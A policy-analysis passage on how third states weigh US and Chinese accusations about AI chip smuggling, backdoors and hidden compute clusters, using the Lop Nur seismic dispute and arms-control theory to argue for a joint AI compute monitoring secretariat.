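If a government is reluctant to confirm an accusation, its confirmation is as strong as an impartial government's, but its denial is much weaker evidence. The reverse is true of a government eager to confirm the accusation. A reluctant government's confirmation could be even stronger than an impartial one's if its officials first hide the doubtful findings and publish only those they cannot explain away.

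Political scientists reason similarly about the UN Security Council. Its approval of a military operation that the United States wants is informative mainly because some members had reasons to refuse. In November 1990 the Soviet Union, long Iraq's main arms supplier, voted to authorise force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Its vote persuaded doubtful governments more than Britain's did, because Washington could count on Britain.

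By this standard the Malaysian seizures deserve considerable weight, since they confirm that smugglers use the country's main airport. But they also partly serve Malaysia's interest, because a government that wants to keep receiving chips benefits from being seen to catch smugglers. The seizures involved only a few dozen servers from a syndicate. If Malaysia announced that a major data centre tenant had shipped thousands of chips to China, the finding would harm the country far more and deserve more belief.

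The same rule applies to Chinese accusations. If Germany or Japan found a backdoor in an Nvidia chip, it would be confirming a charge against its main ally and would have to worry about its own data centres. If Russia confirmed one, that would add very little, because Russia would welcome the result whether or not it was true.

### The licence rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, citing the risk of diversion. The rule exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

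The separate restriction on serving Chinese companies from overseas data centres applies above a total processing performance of 12 million. BIS calculates each chip's score by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

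The exemption affects how third states judge the accusation behind the rule, because an American cloud company can still bring chips to Johor without a licence while its Malaysian competitor needs one. The distinction has a sensible purpose, since BIS can police American companies more easily when they are subject to American courts. But it also gives those companies an advantage over local firms, and a Malaysian official could suspect that this was partly intended.

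The rule gives a host government that wants licences for its companies more reason to look cooperative, though it doesn't require the government to agree that smuggling took place. It therefore matters whether a government acted before or after the rule. Singapore's fraud charges, the Keelung indictment and the Malaysian airport seizures all came before it.

They may still reflect American influence, even though they came earlier. Reuters reported that Malaysia introduced its export permits in 2025 under US pressure. Malaysian ministers were also already expecting tighter controls when they changed their account of Megaspeed. Singapore's investigation seems more independent, because the police had already started it when BIS arrived and their decision about Huang did not help Washington.

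Malaysia's later steps seem to reflect compliance with US restrictions more than its own findings about Megaspeed. On 23 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, and Malaysia then told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to host or do business with them. A data centre that did so could lose its own supply of chips, so Malaysia had reason to warn operators even if it thought Megaspeed was innocent. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its RM233 billion semiconductor trade with the United States.

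Strong enough pressure could turn a reluctant host into an eager one. Outsiders should then rely less on a Malaysian announcement that chips went to China, for which the table gives 39% instead of 86%. They should rely more on a Malaysian announcement that all the chips are accounted for, because Malaysia would be contradicting the government that licenses its chips. Physical evidence loses less of its value if customs officers let outsiders inspect the seized servers and check the serial numbers with Nvidia, because the officers' reasons for searching would then matter little.

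Malaysia has resisted some American demands. Anwar told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would refuse similar limits on Chinese and other investors (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). On 6 December he called the American restrictions quite worrying but under control for now, and said that Johari would help assess their impact (Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions*, 2026).

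Singapore was still reviewing the rule the day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). A week later, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated that Singapore does not enforce American export controls. He said the two countries were working on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement" (*S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, Wong, 2026). Asked whether Washington had helped enough with the Megaspeed case, he said Singapore had not received all the information it requested. His answer suggests that Singapore is not too afraid of Washington to contradict it.

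### Lessons from cyberattack attribution

Governments have more experience judging public accusations about hacking, which, like those about AI compute, are hard to verify without secret intelligence. In July 2021 the United States accused hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security of breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world. Britain also blamed Chinese state-backed hackers. The European Union said only that the attacks had come from Chinese territory, and NATO acknowledged the statements of the United States, Britain and Canada but made no finding of its own.

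These differences show that allies do not simply repeat American accusations, but they are a poor measure of what each government believes. An EU government might be convinced that Beijing was responsible but prefer wording that protects its trade, while a close intelligence partner might sign a stronger statement out of loyalty. Several of the accusing governments also share intelligence with one another, so their statements are not independent evidence.

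China has found it harder to get this kind of support. In September 2022 a Chinese agency accused the NSA of hacking a university in Xi'an and published technical details of the alleged tools, but no comparable group of governments endorsed the charge. It is unclear whether other governments found the evidence weak or just did not want to side publicly with Beijing. China has fewer allies to ask, and endorsements from friendly governments would persuade few people in Europe or Japan.

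Researchers could use a survey experiment to test how far people in other countries believe American and Chinese accusations. They could show people in Malaysia or Brazil the same accusation with the same evidence, and change only whether it came from Washington or Beijing. This would be a better test than general opinion polls about the two countries, because people who dislike the accuser may still believe a particular charge.

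### What a third state could check for itself

The three accusations below differ greatly in how much a third state can find out with its own powers.

| Accusation | What a third state can check | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company received smuggled chips | Customs files, warehouses and company accounts on its own territory | American sales records and proof of arrival in China |
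| Nvidia's chips contain a backdoor | The chips in its own data centres | Design files, firmware and chips of the model sold in China |
| The United States has an undeclared cluster | Satellite images and its own exports to America | American records or access to the site |

Third states are best placed to test smuggling accusations. Malaysian police can search a warehouse in Johor and question the people who signed the shipping forms. They can also clear an honest company by finding its servers still installed and running. But their powers end at the border. Once a server has left for Hong Kong, they need help from Chinese officials, who have little reason to confirm an American accusation.

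A third state can investigate an alleged backdoor by testing similar chips that it already owns. Singapore, for example, could record everything an Nvidia server sends over the network and have engineers look for hidden commands, without asking either government. But most countries have the H100 or other Hopper chips, not the H20 made for China, and finding nothing in those would not rule out a function added only to the H20. A government that had spent billions on Nvidia hardware might also prefer not to search thoroughly, so its failure to find a backdoor would be weaker evidence, while a report that it had found one would be more credible.

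Taiwan could examine evidence that other third states cannot, because its company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips and has the layouts printed onto the silicon. Engineers there could compare the H20's layout with the H100's. However, they would be examining an important customer's product, and they would not see the firmware that Nvidia adds later.

Third states would find an undeclared American cluster the hardest to investigate, because neither satellite images nor Taiwan's export records would reveal one inside a commercial data centre. The governments most likely to know more are close intelligence partners of the United States, and they would be very unlikely to publicly confirm a Chinese accusation.

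Smuggled chips on their way to China usually pass through a third country, where customs officers may find them. A hidden cluster in the United States could use chips already in the country, so third states would have no shipment to inspect. Even if both countries broke a future compute agreement equally often, third states would therefore confirm more American accusations than Chinese ones, and the number of confirmed cases would be a poor guide to which country cheated more.

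## What an independent monitoring body would add

A monitoring body with its own instruments could test accusations that neither Washington nor Beijing will document and that other countries cannot check themselves. No such body exists for AI compute, but one has existed for nuclear tests since the 1990s. In February 2026 the United States made an accusation against China that this body's instruments could partly check.

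### The accusation about Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said that China was also preparing tests with yields equal to hundreds of tonnes of TNT, and that it had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the energy reaches the surrounding rock. The full speech is in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026).

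The United States has accused China of conducting a nuclear test. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Both countries have signed the treaty but neither has ratified it, and it is not yet in force.

The accusation was useful to the United States in several ways. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired the day before, and DiNanno was arguing for a new agreement that would include China. President Trump had also said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, says the American testing moratorium has a clause allowing a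 return to testing if another state tests.

Asia Times asks why Washington would have kept quiet for more than five years if it had compelling evidence in 2020. One innocent explanation is that it did not yet know how to interpret the evidence. Rodgers and Bermudez note in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that American scientists ran experiments between 2021 and 2023 on how to recognise small, concealed explosions, and that the results may have made officials more confident.

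### What the seismic network recorded

The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of 307 stations that detect vibrations in the ground and sea, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive material. Its head responded on the day of the speech in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026), saying that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at the time alleged. He said it can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb.

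On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time of the alleged test as 9:18 GMT and its magnitude as 2.75. The same day, Floyd (2026) disclosed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the limit, and Floyd said it was impossible to assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

The two statements are compatible because the network can detect vibrations much weaker than those it can identify. But the first statement alone gives no hint that there was a signal. A monitoring body should probably publish two limits, one for detecting an event and one for identifying it.

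SWP reports that the State Department puts the recorded signal at the equivalent of 10 tonnes, a fiftieth of the network's limit. To get the true yield of a decoupled test, an analyst multiplies:

true yield = apparent yield × decoupling factor

The decoupling factor is 20 to 40 in hard rock, which gives 200 to 400 tonnes, and has reached 70 in a salt dome, which would give 700 tonnes. Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nur suits decoupling because it is a salt lake, but Liang reports that China's past tests there took place in granite or other rock.

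SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes points to a nuclear test, because it would be too large for a permitted experiment with conventional explosives. This argument is partly circular, because the yield is only that high if somebody decoupled the explosion. Without decoupling, it was about 10 tonnes.

SWP also interprets the second signal as the collapse of the cavity after the blast. A collapse should happen in the same place as the explosion, yet the two locations Floyd published are about 60 kilometres apart. Location estimates for such weak events can be badly wrong, so the gap does not refute this interpretation, but it does not support it either. SWP places the event beneath the test site, while the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* puts both locations more than 100 kilometres away from it.

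Other evidence has not settled the matter. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a small signal whose shape fits an explosion, but said that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it. Liang reports that NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese institute JIIA, notes that nobody has announced detecting radioactive material, which would be direct evidence.

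Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reanalyzed the network's data using a more sensitive method that compares new signals with recordings of past events in the same area. The method found 30 events in the region over three days, where the CTBTO's standard bulletin lists one. Most happened during the day and in places with known activity, which suggests mining and other industry. An analyst still needs to review the results, and Kitov does not identify any of the 30 as a test.

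### How governments used the readings

On 11 February, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said Floyd's first statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). But Floyd could have made the same statement whether or not China had tested, because a decoupled test of a few hundred tonnes would probably have produced a signal too small for the network to identify. In the terms of the earlier arithmetic, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

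After the second statement, a reporter asked the Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning about the two small events. Mao repeated the denial and did not mention the events (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*).

The United States also relied on the network, with Yeaw basing the public case on a recording from a CTBTO station in Kazakhstan, according to AP's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*. The American charge and the CTBTO's reading therefore rest largely on the same recording and are not independent evidence.

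Other governments mostly stayed out of the dispute over China's alleged nuclear tests. Russia backed China and cited China's own denial (Internazionale's *Kremlin says neither China nor Russia have carried out secret nuclear tests*, 2026). PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from a Polish institute, noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge.

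The network was still useful. Anyone who doubts Yeaw can check the time and the two locations in a record that neither government owns. Outside seismologists could still reanalyse the recordings when DiNanno spoke, more than five years after they were made. The network also limits what an accuser can plausibly claim. If DiNanno had alleged an ordinary five-kilotonne test, ten times the detection limit, Floyd's first statement would have come close to refuting it.

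The dispute over suspected tests below the limit remains unresolved. The treaty provides for consultations and on-site inspections in such cases, but only once it is in force. That requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China. *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were discussing the suspected tests privately in September 2026.

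### The Group of Scientific Experts

The network's methods are older than the treaty. In 1976 governments at the Geneva disarmament talks set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which included seismologists from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. Its job was to work out how countries could pool their seismic records, and its members did not have to agree on whether to ban tests.

It learned largely by running trials. In 1984, stations around the world exchanged brief measurements, such as signal arrival times, over the weather services' communications network. In a second trial, in 1991, they exchanged full recordings. In the third, which began in 1995 while diplomats were negotiating the treaty, stations sent data continuously to an experimental centre near Washington, the forerunner of the one in Vienna.

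It mattered that the methods came first, because before an accusation neither side knows which method will favour it, and experts can argue about methods on their merits. Afterwards, choosing a decoupling factor of 20 or 70 looks like taking sides. Daley notes that opponents of a test ban used real uncertainty about decoupling to pick the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and then call the ban unverifiable.

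The group's work took two decades, and it had existing arms-control institutions to build on. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. The teams would agree in advance on how someone might try to cheat, disclose their funding and publish their margins of error, and others would repeat the tests.

As a modest first exercise, American and Chinese analysts could each estimate the power use and chip counts of the same ten data centres from the same satellite images, then compare their estimates with the operators' meter readings.

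### Why a state may hide what it finds

A government that does its own monitoring can exaggerate what it finds or keep quiet about it. Carnegie and Carson model the second problem with three states. The first may break a nuclear rule, the second is an enforcer, such as the United States, that observes the violation, and the third decides whether to break the rule too. The enforcer can publicise the violation or spend resources to hide it.

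Suppose the enforcer values compliance by both other states at 10, by one at 5 and by neither at 0, and loses 1 by hiding a violation. If publicity would make the violator stop, the enforcer gets 10 by disclosing the violation. If the violator would carry on and the third state would copy it, the enforcer gets 0 by disclosing the violation and 4 by hiding it. It therefore hides the violations it cannot stop, which also spares the violator the sanctions that publicity would bring.

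Hiding what happened works only if the third state can't infer it from the enforcer's silence. When Carnegie and Carson assume that every state knows the others' motives, the third state works out what happened, so the enforcer has no reason to hide it.

They compare this with a non-strategic monitor, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which cannot choose to hide a violation. Silence from such a monitor means it has found nothing, whereas an enforcer's silence could also mean that it found a violation it could not stop. Under a compute agreement, for example, Washington might keep quiet about an oversized Chinese cluster for fear that Gulf states would abandon their own limits if they knew.

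A monitor that always publishes its findings can do harm. In the example, it would report the unstoppable violation, the third state would cheat too, and the agreement would collapse. But a state tempted to cheat could no longer hope that the enforcer would conceal the violation.

The model leaves out false accusations, because the monitor acts only after a real violation. It therefore probably understates what an independent body would add to a dispute in which both accusers have something to gain, because a body with nothing to gain would also have less reason to invent a violation.

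### Why states refuse to be watched

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments so often turn down monitoring that would make an agreement possible. An agreement has to make cheating unattractive. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, their condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is the total the two parties save by having an agreement, which is the most the rival can offer as a reward for complying. G is what the cheat gains from success compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

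With λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 30 and k = 0.5, the expected gain from cheating is 2.5. If satellites and spies give the rival a 5% chance of detecting it, the expected loss is 1.45, so the state cheats. If inspectors raise the chance to 20%, the expected loss rises to 2.8 and the agreement holds.

But inspectors may also learn how to attack a base, or where the country is weak. If they learn enough, the monitoring state may do better by breaking the agreement and using the information. An innocent state that expects this will keep the inspectors out.

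Coe and Vaynman argue that after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Its refusals left other governments unsure whether its weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers managed to limit battleships and other large warships, which spies could count without permission.

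Outsiders can photograph a 100-megawatt data centre from space, so they can monitor it, like a battleship, without the owner's consent. Examining a training log is more like an inspection, which needs consent and carries the risk of leaks that Daley worries about. This suggests that a monitoring body should start with the evidence that needs the least consent.

### A joint secretariat for AI compute

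OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects, and that tracking computing power and energy use would help. Under Daley's more specific proposal, the United States and China would require advance declaration of any training run above a set amount of computation. A jointly governed technical secretariat would receive narrowly defined records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories. If the secretariat found signs of a violation, it could request managed access, a visit with agreed limits on what inspectors see.

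The two governments would also agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what its consequences would be. Daley assumes that each government wants early warning of the other's progress. A state that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

The secretariat could begin with some measurements and add others later.

| Measurement | When it could start | Whose consent it needs |
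|---|---|---|
| Archive of satellite images of large sites | At once | Nobody's, as long as companies sell the images |
| Random powered-on chip checks at declared sites | Once the two sides agree on procedures | The host's |
| Meters on incoming power cables | After trials at real sites | The host's |
| Daily commitments to training logs | At once in simple form, years later with secure hardware | The operator's and, for signatures, the chipmaker's |

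The image archive and the log commitments are urgent because nobody can create them afterwards. An accusation made in 2032 about a training run in 2027 could be tested only if someone had kept records in 2027, as the seismic network did in 2020.

The body would publish a **detection limit** for hidden sites. A reasonable first target would be 100 megawatts, since public surveys already miss many smaller sites. The secretariat should establish the actual limit with blind trials. If its analysts found all 59 of 59 randomly chosen sites above that size, it could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of similar sites. They would probably miss more of the sites that somebody was trying to hide.

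Even a reliable detection limit of 100 megawatts would leave a lot of room for cheating. A site that size filled with H100s could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training in a little over two days. The Blackwell cluster that DeepSeek is suspected of using would have drawn only 5 to 7 megawatts, so a secretariat relying on satellites would have had to say roughly what Floyd said about the two small events.

Under the test-ban treaty, the secretariat supplies data and analysis, and the member states make the final judgment on any event. The same division would suit AI compute, because there is less reason to pressure a technician who reports megawatts than one who declares a country guilty. American and Chinese analysts could process the same data separately and publish any disagreement, while technicians from other countries make the site visits. For the most sensitive tests, Daley suggests a panel that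 both sides trust or have cleared, which would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are.

The CTBTO costs its members roughly $130 million a year. A monitoring body with the same budget would cost about $8 a year for each of the roughly 17 million H100-equivalents in the United States and China, which is trivial for chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars. But a levy per chip would make American owners pay about five-sixths of the total and give Washington leverage over the body. It would be safer for the two governments to pay equal shares two years ahead. Late payment is a real risk, since SWP reported in August that Washington had not yet paid its 2026 contribution to the CTBTO.

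### A check at the request of the accused

Arms-control inspections usually start with a complaint from another state, but an accused state should also be able to request one. Suppose Washington again said that DeepSeek had Blackwells at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and this time named the site. Beijing could ask the secretariat to test that claim. The secretariat would retrieve its archived images and log commitments for the relevant dates, then send a team to start up a random sample of servers. The team would need to arrive within days, because a few trucks could remove 2,500 chips.

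The secretariat would have to announce every request and publish every result. Otherwise a guilty state could request checks in private until it passed one. With the earlier measurement, which misses 20% of violations, a guilty state that tried five times would pass at least once 67% of the time, if the misses were independent. A published pass would then lower a listener's suspicion from 27% to about 20%, rather than to 7%.

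The United States could use the same procedure if China accused it of running an undeclared cluster on a commercial campus. It would be much less likely to do so for a classified site, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give.

China has had a similar option at Lop Nur, where it could offer visits without a treaty. Rodgers and Bermudez propose reciprocal visits to the American, Russian and Chinese test sites. SWP reports that China and Russia declined when the Biden administration invited them to observe the Nevada site. Accepting would have made it harder for China to explain a later refusal to open Lop Nur, though it would not have obliged China to open the site.

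### Could either power block or capture it?

The history of the test ban strongly supports this objection. Thirty years after the treaty opened for signature, its inspection powers still cannot be used, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. China has restricted data from monitoring stations on its territory, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026). Yeaw says China also refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site. The White House has already rejected global control of AI in principle.

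Yet the station in Kazakhstan recorded the events of June 2020 despite China's restrictions, because seismic waves cross borders. AI compute gives off no comparable signal. A host government can keep power readings and training logs from leaving a site, so an AI secretariat would have to rely on satellite images and the records of countries that chips pass through. It would therefore be easier to block than the CTBTO.

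A monitoring body for AI compute might also be easier to capture than the seismic network's secretariat. Outsiders such as Kitov can reanalyse the seismic data, so a biased secretariat would risk exposure. Raw data from inside a data centre would have to stay confidential, so fewer people could check the compute body's work. That body would also depend on Nvidia and Huawei for lists of their chips.

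Automatic publication would help, because neither government could delay an awkward result by withholding consent. A rule on timing would also help. Floyd's second statement came out on the same day as Yeaw's details, and JIIA suspects that the CTBTO and Washington had been in contact. Any such contact may have been proper, but a body that released its readings on a fixed schedule would not have to explain the timing.

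A group of other countries could also start monitoring without the United States or China. They could buy satellite images, pool their customs records on AI servers, and publish the results along with the smallest amount of computing capacity that tests show their methods can detect. The US government could press American companies not to sell them images, but European companies sell such images too. The group could provide useful information about a gigawatt site in Texas or Inner Mongolia, but almost none about the computations running there.
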